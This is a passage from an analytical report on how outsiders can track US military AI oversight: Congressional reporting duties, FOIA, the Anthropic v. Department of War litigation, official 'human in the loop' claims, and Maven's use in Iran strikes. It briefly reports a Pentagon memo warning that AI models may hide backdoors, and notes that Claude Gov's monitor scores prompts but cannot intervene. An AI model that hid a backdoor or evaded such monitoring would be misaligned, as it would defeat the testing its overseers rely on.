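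Section 251 is the weakest of the three. The briefing it requires may leave no document and can come up to 30 days after the change. The wording in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) covers only a "modification" to Directive 3000.09, whereas both later laws also cover any replacement. If Hegseth cancelled the directive and issued a new one under another number, his lawyers could make a somewhat strained argument that he owed the committees no briefing.

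None of the three duties appears to have led to a public document by early December 2026. In two cases there may have been nothing to provide, because the Pentagon owes a briefing only if it changes the directive and a notice only if it waives a review. But the yearly report was due on 31 December 2025 even if the Pentagon had nothing to list. The Pentagon may well have delivered it. The law requires an unclassified report but doesn't require anyone to publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether it was delivered. The second yearly report is due on 31 December 2026.

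The legal research group LawAI points to other provisions of the fiscal 2026 act that deal with AI in general, including a steering committee on the future of AI (section 1535) and a framework for assessing AI models.

### How to follow Congress from outside

The most useful questions at a public hearing are narrow ones whose answers someone could later prove wrong, such as how many waivers the Deputy Secretary has issued. Members also send officials written "questions for the record" after a hearing, and the answers normally appear in the published transcript, often months later. Nominees answer long questionnaires before their hearings, and Moring described the inspector general's powers in one of these. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, so a precise answer from a named official is better evidence than a press statement. Officials can still answer vaguely, but a vague answer to a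 narrow question is worth noting.

Committees also order studies in the reports they publish alongside their bills. These orders, called directive report language, aren't law, but agencies usually follow them because the same committees will write next year's bill. GAO's audit of responsible AI began with such an order. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a list of amendments from 2026, includes an order to assess how the Pentagon will deploy code securely as AI-enabled cyber threats grow. Other items on the list set a deadline of 1 December 2026 for a report or briefing. An outsider can note these dates and ask the sponsor's office what the committee received.

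According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its latest defense bill almost entirely in closed session, so the public can read the bill but not the senators' reasons for it. The bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would also repeal some existing reporting requirements, so if a regular report stops appearing, the first thing to check is whether Congress still requires it.

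Letters from individual members have no legal force, but anyone can read the ones they publish. Two letters from the summer of 2026 show how much such letters can reveal.

### The overdue report on DOT&E

Congress wanted a report on the reorganisation of DOT&E within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act. The Pentagon had not submitted it by May 2026, a year after Hegseth ordered the cuts. On 12 August, Democratic members of both Armed Services committees complained to Hegseth about this in a letter posted on Senator Warren's website (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked 26 questions and wanted answers by 26 August. Neither a reply nor the report appears to have become public.

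The letter is still useful, partly because of its footnotes. One cites a reply that Carroll Quade, then in charge of DOT&E, sent Warren in August 2025. According to the lawmakers, the Pentagon acknowledged in that reply that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team once associated with Elon Musk, was involved in the internal review behind the cuts. Warren's office has the reply on file. The Pentagon does answer some letters, but an outsider may learn of an answer only when a member of Congress quotes from it a year later.

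The lawmakers also cite two laws that outsiders can check against public records. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Secretary to request sufficient money for DOT&E to do its job. The next request, in April 2026, would cut the office's funding by more than half. The lawmakers conclude from GAO's audit that the Pentagon is not meeting the requirement. They may be right, but GAO documented a loss of capacity, and how much money is "sufficient" is a matter of judgment.

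The second law concerns DOT&E's annual reports, which the office took off its website in July. If a report is classified or controlled, the director must also give Congress a version that is "unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". The lawmakers say Congress always intended the public to have these reports. The passage they quote requires only that the director send the reports to Congress, so removing them from the website may not have broken it.

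Congress seems to have noticed that weakness. A new version of the annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has a section headed "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation; availability of annual reports". The signers of the August letter had objected to both the loss of senior deputies and the missing reports. Negotiators probably added the part about annual reports in response to their disappearance, since the House had passed its earlier bill and the Senate committee had finished its own before then. The bill's sponsor is the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, which suggests that the concern isn't confined to Democrats.

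### Gallego's letter about the directive

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June 2026 to ask what the Pentagon was considering as it revised Directive 3000.09. About a week later, Gallego had not received a reply, according to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article on the Washington news site NOTUS. The lack of a reply meant little, because a week is a short time for the Pentagon to respond.

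An unnamed defense official did respond to NOTUS, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when troops use autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such statement, and the official didn't address Gallego's question about the revision.

The September deadline for the update has since passed with no new text made public, and no reply to Gallego appears to be public either. Hegseth may have answered privately, as Quade did with Warren. If the Pentagon has issued an update, section 251 entitles the defense committees to a briefing on the reasons for it, which a single senator's letter cannot secure.

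### What a missed deadline shows

A late report means the Pentagon has failed to inform Congress, and the committees can't oversee what they don't know about. But it's poor evidence that officials have stopped reviewing weapons. DOT&E could approve test plans every week and still be late with a report to Congress on its own staffing. Similarly, officials might have held every senior review on time even if the first yearly report on autonomous weapons never reached the committees. If that report did arrive on time, its four lists could still be empty.

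The overdue DOT&E report shows a little more than that, because it was supposed to contain an analysis that the office was still working on in June 2026. The Pentagon had therefore made the cuts at least a year before it could tell Congress what effects they had. This is evidence of poor planning. The cuts could also matter for AI weapons, because DOT&E has a seat on the working group that advises officials on senior reviews. With fewer staff, DOT&E may contribute less to these reviews, even when they still take place.

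A missed deadline is also weak evidence of change, because Congress requires so many reports from the Pentagon that some will be late under any administration. The number of required reports rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures in Rogelberg (2026), *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*.

### Reports that AI helps to write

Pentagon officials say they now use AI to draft some of these reports. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, described loading the papers into an AI tool and getting a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. His figures sound more like an illustration than a measurement. Another official, Jacob Glassman, had a short-staffed team use GenAI.mil for a report to Congress. Rogelberg quotes him as saying the team called it "the best report we've written in the past five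 years". Glassman did not name the report, so outside observers cannot compare it with earlier ones.

There is no public evidence that officials use AI to prepare the reports on autonomous weapons. If they do, polish and length are weaker evidence of the effort behind a report. A long, careful report used to show at least that several people had spent weeks on the subject. A model can now produce the same text from documents that nobody has read closely, and it can leave out a weapon or get a date wrong. The official who signs the report is still responsible for it, but may have checked it less thoroughly.

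When AI can draft reports to Congress, specific entries keep more of their value than general statements. Committee staff can check a dated approval by asking for the signed memo, but they have no similar way to check a paragraph about the Pentagon's commitment to rigorous review. AI also makes drafting time a weaker excuse for lateness. If drafting takes five hours, a report that is months overdue is probably waiting for data, clearance or a decision to send it.

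### The defense bills for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the more ambitious of the two original bills, S. 4784, by 18 to 9 on 10 June 2026. The bill's AI provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Arms Control Association reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted those provisions into the base text. They would regulate the military's use of AI but also tell the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

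These provisions would affect what observers can see in different ways:

| Senate provision | What it would make visible |
|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" becomes a legal requirement | Little by itself |
| The senior review becomes law, with criteria for testing | Any attempt to drop or loosen it, because Congress would have to change the law |
| Systems keep records of the data and logic behind target selection | Why a system picked a target, for investigators with access |
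| A repository collects failures, unintended behavior and near misses | How often things go wrong, and with which systems |
| The Pentagon reports incidents and shares details of AI safety tests with Congress | Whether systems met their requirements, at least to the committees |

The second provision would do the most to protect the review, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive the review once it was law. The repository would improve the evidence most, though not immediately. Reported incidents would probably rise in the first years as staff learned to report them, and there would be no count from before 2025 for comparison. Most of this information would also stay inside the government.

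NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like. The committee listed features that systems must have, including ways for an operator to supervise them, stop an attack and take manual control. But the objection still holds for actual strikes, because a weapon with all of these features can leave its operator only two seconds to decide.

Senators and experts disagree about how much of this belongs in law. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months, which favors leaving the details to a directive that officials can revise. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, isn't very worried about the coming update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thinks Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions about force.

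The committee also gave DOT&E the job of making sure these systems work in realistic conditions, in the same year the Pentagon asked to cut the office's budget. If the bill passed without more money for DOT&E, the office would have less capacity to apply a stronger written rule.

The House bill, H.R. 8800, was less detailed. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but leave the details to officials. Outsiders would gain little beyond a new text to read. The House passed the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. A week earlier, a motion for the Senate to take up its own version had failed because the vote, 50 to 46, fell short of the 60 needed. The last step listed in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is another motion to take up the Senate version, on 27 July.

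The text of 8 December appears to be the compromise between the chambers, since it combines sections from both and refers to a joint explanatory statement. It was still a bill on that date. *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (Carter, 2026) reports that the bill leaves out the $350 billion in mandatory funding the White House wanted. Nearly all the $54.6 billion request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group depends on that funding.

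The Arms Control Association warned in the summer that the Senate's AI provisions faced an uncertain path. A claim that Congress has required incident reports or written the senior review into law should therefore cite a section of the final act. Section 217 of the December text concerns a "test and evaluation repository", which, judging by its heading, is for test data and isn't the Senate's repository of incidents, despite the similar name.

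## Released records, court filings and contracts

Anyone can ask the Pentagon for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), including reports that Congress has received but not published. Requests are slow, and the Pentagon can refuse many that concern weapons. A lawsuit can reveal more, as happened when Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026.

### How a request works

1. Find the right office. CDAO, DOT&E and the Under Secretary for Policy come under a FOIA office that serves the Secretary's staff and the Joint Staff. The military services and the inspector general have their own.
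2. Describe a record that staff can find with reasonable effort. They don't have to answer questions or create new documents, so they can turn down "How many senior reviews took place in 2025?" A better request is for "the log used to track senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 since January 2023". Starting before 2025 provides a baseline.
3. Settle the fees. Journalists and university researchers pay only for copies, and the first 100 pages are free. Most other non-commercial requesters also pay for searches longer than two hours. Anyone can ask for a waiver if the release would significantly improve public understanding of the government.
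4. Wait. The law gives the agency 20 working days to decide, plus 10 in unusual circumstances. In practice, requests to the Pentagon often take months, and those that need several offices to review classified pages can take years. The department's annual FOIA report gives typical waits for each of its parts.
5. Appeal a refusal to a more senior official, usually within 90 days. This costs nothing.
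6. Sue in federal court if the appeal fails, or earlier if the agency misses its deadline. The agency must then justify what it withholds, usually in a list that gives each document's date, author and subject. That list can show that reviews took place even if the judge lets the agency keep every page.

Four of the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions matter most for military AI. The first covers properly classified information, and judges seldom overrule officials on it. The second covers anything another statute protects. One statute lets the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the imagery side of Maven, withhold even the number of its employees. The third covers trade secrets and confidential business information, and companies can object before a release. The fourth covers internal deliberations, such as drafts and legal advice, and officials would probably apply it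 to the legal review of a weapon. It doesn't normally cover plain facts or final decisions.

Officials must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Sometimes they refuse to say whether a record exists. A "controlled unclassified" marking is not an exemption, so they need another reason to withhold a page with that marking.

The Pentagon admits that it classifies too much. Lawrence reports that an August 2026 notice about the Air Force's classification software described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. The backlog figure doesn't measure FOIA delays, but the memo launching the pilot program acknowledged that outdated procedures delay the release of important information.

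### Which records to ask for

The most useful records would fill gaps in the evidence from audits and reports to Congress:

| Record | What it could show | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Log of senior reviews, with dates and outcomes | Whether reviews continue at the same rate as before 2025 | Classification, or a refusal to say whether a log exists |
| The yearly report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons | Approvals, waivers and refusals | A classified annex |
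| DOT&E's report for fiscal 2026 | What the smaller office accomplished | Few, since the law requires a version free of controls |
| Meeting dates of the Responsible AI Working Council and the Barrier Removal Board | Whether they meet | Few, although staff may black out names |
| Staffing memos and monthly headcounts for the Responsible AI Division | How many people worked there in January 2025 | Nobody may have kept monthly figures |
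| Totals of operators who completed training on a system | Whether a condition for fielding was met | The records may be spread across the services |

Counts and dates are generally the best records to request first, because they reveal less about how a weapon works than a test report does, and the exemption for deliberations rarely covers them. The watchdogs have also released this kind of information. The inspector general published the title and date of the Maven report but none of its text, and GAO reported when the council had stopped meeting and how many posts were filled.

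The senior review is a partial exception, because by 2023 officials were treating even basic facts about it as classified. Officials may also argue that an adversary could combine harmless details into something sensitive. The yearly report to Congress may therefore be a better target than the log, because the law requires its main text to be unclassified.

### What requests and inventories have produced

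In one of the better known FOIA cases on AI and defense, the privacy group EPIC sought records from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission was a temporary federal body that advised the president and Congress. EPIC requested the records in 2019 and sued the same year. That December a judge ruled that FOIA covered the commission, which then had to release documents, including slides on China's technology industry. The documents show some of the commission's thinking but not how the Pentagon reviews weapons.

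No count of senior reviews is public, though someone may have obtained one through FOIA without publicizing it. A published refusal of such a request would also be informative, because the reason given can indicate whether officials consider the number secret or have no record of it.

The Pentagon is exempt from the federal inventory of AI uses, so finding no targeting software there doesn't show whether the military uses any. But if a military service listed its high-impact uses under Biden's 2024 framework, that list is a record that someone can still request.

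### How Anthropic and the Pentagon ended up in court

The best public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, for national security work. Claude Gov's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

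In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors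 to end all business with the company.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. Ten days later, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026), the company received the formal determination behind one of the designations, which was dated 3 March. By late April the public file in one case included a four-volume appendix of more than 400 pages, while a FOIA request for the same papers might still have been in a queue.

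### What officials said under oath

People who sign a sworn declaration can face prosecution for lying in it, and the other side can respond with its own evidence. Lawyers also have a duty to correct false statements to a court, while press offices seldom issue such formal corrections. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the government's lawyers filed a letter on 12 May updating statements in their brief and in a declaration.

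The declarations of Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, show how a court can test such claims. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk that a future version might contain something harmful. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

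Sworn statements are still partisan, because lawyers help write them and witnesses choose what to include. According to Parloff, who covered the July hearing for the legal site Lawfare, both sides agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record. There was therefore no trial at which lawyers could cross-examine Michael or Anthropic's witnesses. Lin calls a fact "undisputed" when the other side produced no evidence against it, even if no one has checked it independently.

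The most reliable statements in court filings are those that hurt the side making them. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people can't readily inspect.

### What the case reveals about safeguards

The most useful evidence concerns testing. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work, swore that cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and a baseline. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. It had an interest in describing them as thorough, because good tests would make sabotage harder. But the government's lawyers relied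 on the same description, so both sides accept that the tests take place.

This supports the claim that testing has continued, which few public documents do. It doesn't show what the tests found or whether they covered targeting. With no earlier figure for comparison, it also doesn't show whether the Pentagon tests more or less than it used to.

The government's argument also raises doubt about how much the Pentagon's own tests achieve. In a four-page memo of 2 March that contained the whole official case for the designation, Michael warned that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and could hide biases or backdoors. Lin found nothing in the record to explain why the Pentagon's tests would miss such tampering. If they would miss it, the weakness affects every vendor's model, since the government conceded that Claude is no worse than the others. Otherwise, the case for the designation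 was weaker than Michael suggested.

The record also shows a breach of procedure. The Pentagon's regulations require the Under Secretary for Intelligence to assess the risk before such a designation. Michael assessed it instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He testified that his office had taken over these assessments for AI after the 2025 reorganisations, but nobody had changed the regulation. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he did not do so in his letters.

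These rules concern suppliers, so the breach doesn't show that officials have skipped a senior review. But Michael's office also makes decisions at the first stage of that review, and the case shows that a duty there can pass to someone else while the published rule stays the same. Critics therefore have a reason to ask for the review files as well as the text of Directive 3000.09.

Much of what outsiders want to know was never part of the case. The judges had to decide how the Pentagon may treat a supplier, so the record contains little about how troops use Claude. Lin wrote that the government had filed its entire administrative record, the papers behind its decision, on the public docket. In the Washington case, no docket entry up to late August is marked as sealed. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026) describes a brief in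 which four organisations tried to broaden the question, arguing that semi-autonomous uses of Claude, which Anthropic's limits allowed, also endanger civilians.

### What the judges decided

The two courts reached opposite results:

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
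| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Latest known step | Appeal against the March ruling still open in October | Request for a rehearing by the full court still pending on 20 November |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The evidence included an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Lin cancelled the designation under one law and barred the government from enforcing its orders.

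In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within his authority because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company could be enough to justify the supply-risk label. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

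The designation under the second law therefore stands for now. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Neither ruling settles whether safeguards have eroded, so the facts in the court files are more useful than the rulings themselves. Lin's decision does not prove that the Pentagon uses AI unlawfully, and the appeals court did not approve the Pentagon's safeguards.

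### What a contract can promise

Lin's order describes three safeguards in the commercial version of Claude: training that shapes how it behaves, software that watches for harmful activity, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software is much weaker. It gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and couldn't see what troops asked Claude to do, so it would probably learn of a breach only if a user, another contractor or a reporter told it. Anthropic said in a statement that its Pentagon contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That is good evidence of the contracts' terms, but not of whether anyone broke them.

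Even a contract that everyone obeys may allow more than the public expects. Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but that prohibition doesn't cover software that proposes targets for a person to approve. The department began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to the judges' order of 8 April, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Both of Anthropic's limits were in force then, so the operations didn't necessarily break them.

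OpenAI, by contrast, accepted "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The article also says that Hegseth's January strategy "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment over the use of force. That is mistaken, because the strategy left Directive 3000.09 in effect.

US law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, so a vendor that accepts "any lawful use" terms without adding its own limits is relying on the Pentagon's safeguards. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on an additional "safety layer". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Amodei knows the technology but runs a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his remark is weak evidence about how well the layer works.

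It can be hard to find out even whether a contract is still in force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government's lawyers later argued that the government had not yet terminated any of Anthropic's federal contracts. The lawyers' statement is probably more reliable for the period before the September ruling, because Anthropic could easily have contradicted it.

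The effort to remove vendors' limits is clear evidence that one kind of written safeguard has weakened since January 2025. The effect on practice is uncertain, because nobody outside the government could check whether the old limits worked. The risk scores recorded by Claude Gov would be better evidence of practice, if the Pentagon keeps them and lets an inspector general or GAO examine them.

Companies now have more reason to keep quiet about such disputes. Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, as Crowell & Moring explains. On 20 November 2026 Trump also ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their dealings with the executive branch, and to withhold any communications that officials consider privileged. If another AI company objects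 to how the military uses its model, Congress may find it harder to learn why. Vendors' public silence is therefore weaker evidence that they are satisfied than it was before Anthropic's dispute.

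## Official statements, leaks and reporting on operations

Nearly everything the public knows about how US troops used AI in combat in 2026 comes from press statements and anonymous tips, which are weaker evidence than sworn court filings.

### "A human is always in the loop"

The unnamed defense official who answered NOTUS in June 2026 said the military ensures that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official also said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully.

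The third claim is correct because the directive holds operators and commanders responsible. The second has no basis in the text. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 update, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The Pentagon has since committed, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) found no other mention of the phrase in the department's strategy and policy.

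The Congressional Research Service matches the popular terms to the directive's categories. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons have one "on the loop", and fully autonomous weapons leave the human "out of the loop". The directive has rules for all three, so it does not require a human in the loop every time. If it did, the senior review would have almost nothing to review. The military has also used weapons without a human in the loop in the past, such as the Phalanx gun.

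One charitable reading is that the official used "loop" for the whole process that leads to an attack, including a commander's decision about when, where and why to switch a weapon on. That fits what the directive means by human judgment, and it would make the statement true. But the statement would then guarantee very little, because a drone that searched for its own targets for an hour would satisfy it as long as somebody had launched the drone on purpose.

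Or the official may have meant that a person currently approves every target that AI software proposes. That would be a substantial claim, and it fits public descriptions of Maven, the targeting software. But the directive can't guarantee this, because it doesn't cover software that isn't a weapon.

The mistake predates this administration. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, wanted a human in any decision to kill a person and thought this "well within our current policies". According to CSIS, the trade outlet Breaking Defense then reported his view as official policy. The 2026 version is therefore poor evidence of a new attempt to mislead. The Pentagon's spokespeople may just be more familiar with the slogan than with the directive.

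Such a statement is weak evidence of practice, like any other routine assurance. It is useful mainly as a commitment. If records later show that a weapon attacked people whom no operator had selected, critics can quote the statement, and the Pentagon will have to explain what it meant. The statement would commit the department more firmly if the official had given their name.

High rank doesn't make a statement more reliable. In March 2026 Trump told reporters that Iran had bombed one of its own schools. Two days later he said he didn't know enough about it. That week The New York Times (2026) reported that the US military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible.

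Official denials can also rule out very little. Press reports said that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had only one person working on civilian harm. According to the Associated Press, the command's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied this but gave no other number. His denial would be true even if only two people were doing that work.

### Four tests for a leak

A leak can show what officials tell each other when they don't expect the public to read it. Four questions help to decide how far to trust one:

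- **Is the document itself public?** If it is, readers can check what the reporter left out.
- **Do separate outlets hold it?** Two newsrooms with their own copies make a forgery unlikely. Ten that quote the first one add nothing.
- **Has the department confirmed it?** Officials sometimes confirm part of a leak by announcing the same plan or by defending it.
- **Is it a draft or an order?** A draft shows what somebody proposed, and an opponent may have leaked it to stop the proposal.

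The memo on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command is a recent case. Vincent reported on it on 2 December 2026, two days after it was dated. The plan itself isn't in doubt, because Hegseth had announced the command in a speech two months earlier (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

| Test | Result for the memo |
|---|---|
| Public document? | No copy accompanies the article, which quotes several passages |
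| Separate outlets? | DefenseScoop has a copy, and a second outlet would need its own to count |
| Confirmed? | Not when the article appeared, though DefenseScoop had asked for comment |
| Draft or order? | Issued by two named officials, Owen West and Max Strasiser, to senior leaders and commanders, with tasks and dates for their own project team |

The memo is probably genuine. Vincent gives its date, length, senders and addressees, all of which the Pentagon could easily have contradicted. The memo also sets deadlines that outsiders can check. The team was to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, confer with Congress about the command's powers by the end of that month, and give Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The last deadline will be the easiest to check because a nomination for a four-star post goes to the Senate.

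The document is also narrow, showing only what the project's leaders want done and by when. Its most important line for oversight concerns Congress. A new combatant command of this kind needs a law, but West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't pass one, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They are evidently prepared to start with the powers he already has. That isn't a plan to break the law, and it doesn't affect the senior review. None of the passages Vincent quotes concerns testing or review, but a one-page timetable would probably omit those even if the command intended to follow every rule.

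### What leaks leave out

Leaks are a biased sample of what happens in the Pentagon, because an official is more likely to call a reporter after watching a commander overrule weapons reviewers than after watching a weapon pass a careful review.

If bad reviews are more likely to leak than proper ones, leaks can make them seem much more common than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials review 100 weapons, 90 properly and 10 badly, and that 1 percent of the proper reviews and 30 percent of the bad ones leak. On average, the public would hear of 3 bad reviews and 0.9 proper ones. About three quarters of the leaked reviews would be bad, compared with a tenth of all reviews.

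Secrecy skews the public record in the other direction. When only a few named people know about a program, a leaker is easy to identify, so the program's worst failures may never become public.

Leakers also have interests. Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, covered the aftermath of the school strike. After an attack, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out the third, a full review of all the intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, and one of them attributed this to "damage control". A US official told CNN that a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace it. The sources may have had a stake in the agency's role, and the official may have had an interest in defending Central Command. But neither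 side disputes that the third stage didn't take place, so that fact is much more reliable than either explanation for it.

Press access also affects what gets out. In October 2025 the Pentagon told reporters with building passes that they could lose them for seeking information that officials had not authorised for release. Most major news organisations rejected the rules and gave up their passes, and the New York Times sued that December. The rules did not stop leaks, as the CNN stories and the December memo show, but reporters lost routine contact with officials. They could no longer walk down a corridor to ask whether a rumour was true or whether a leaked draft had ever been signed. The lost stories were therefore probably the dull ones, about tests that went ahead on schedule, and the remaining coverage is tilted further towards quarrels and scandals.

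Courts can restore reporters' press passes, but those rulings don't protect their sources. In 2025 CNN reported on a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. Hegseth was angry with the agency's leaders, according to Cohen's sources, and its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Cohen's sources also said that the Pentagon and Central Command now restrict even basic planning details about the Iran war, using powers normally reserved for highly sensitive information. If fewer officers know about a mistake, fewer can report it to a journalist or a colleague who could prevent another.

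### AI in Venezuela and Iran

Very little is public about AI in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The main source is a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that military AI is mostly designed for unknown or moving targets, such as Maduro, rather than fixed sites already on a list. Claude might have summarised intercepted messages or helped to plan flights. No official account shows what it did, so the report is evidence that the military used Claude in an operation, but not that Claude chose anyone to attack.

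The evidence is better for the attack on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* also reports official confirmation that AI helped analysts identify potential targets. The officials were describing a success, so they may have exaggerated what the software did, but they are unlikely to have falsely claimed that it was used.

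According to Albergotti, Maven, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, where staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging. It can suggest targets, rank them, and work out the fuel and munitions for an attack, reducing hours or days of work to minutes. Albergotti writes that Claude quickly scans and summarises documents. The New York Times similarly reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to point intelligence officers to places of interest.

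The best known figure from the war is the 1,000 targets of its first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* both use it, as does NOTUS, but for different things:

| Source | What the number counts | What gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | More than 1,000 targets that the software helped to strike | Maven |
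| NOTUS | 1,000 attacks that the model "reportedly" helped to orchestrate | Claude |
| The Decoder | Roughly 1,000 targets that the model suggested | Claude |

CSIS's version is the safest. The other two credit one component instead of the whole platform, and The Decoder also describes help with strikes as choosing targets. That is a large step, because the military had been collecting targets in Iran for decades. Albergotti's sources said that fixed sites normally come from a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers check. Many of the first day's targets were therefore probably on that list long before Maven had any part in planning the attack.

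A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once and planning for the war took weeks, so 86 seconds is not the time someone had to consider each target. CSIS calls the number a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but this is an estimate of capacity and doesn't show whether the checking kept pace. Völkerrechtsblog reports nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days, so roughly half came on the first day, when any strain on the people checking would have been greatest.

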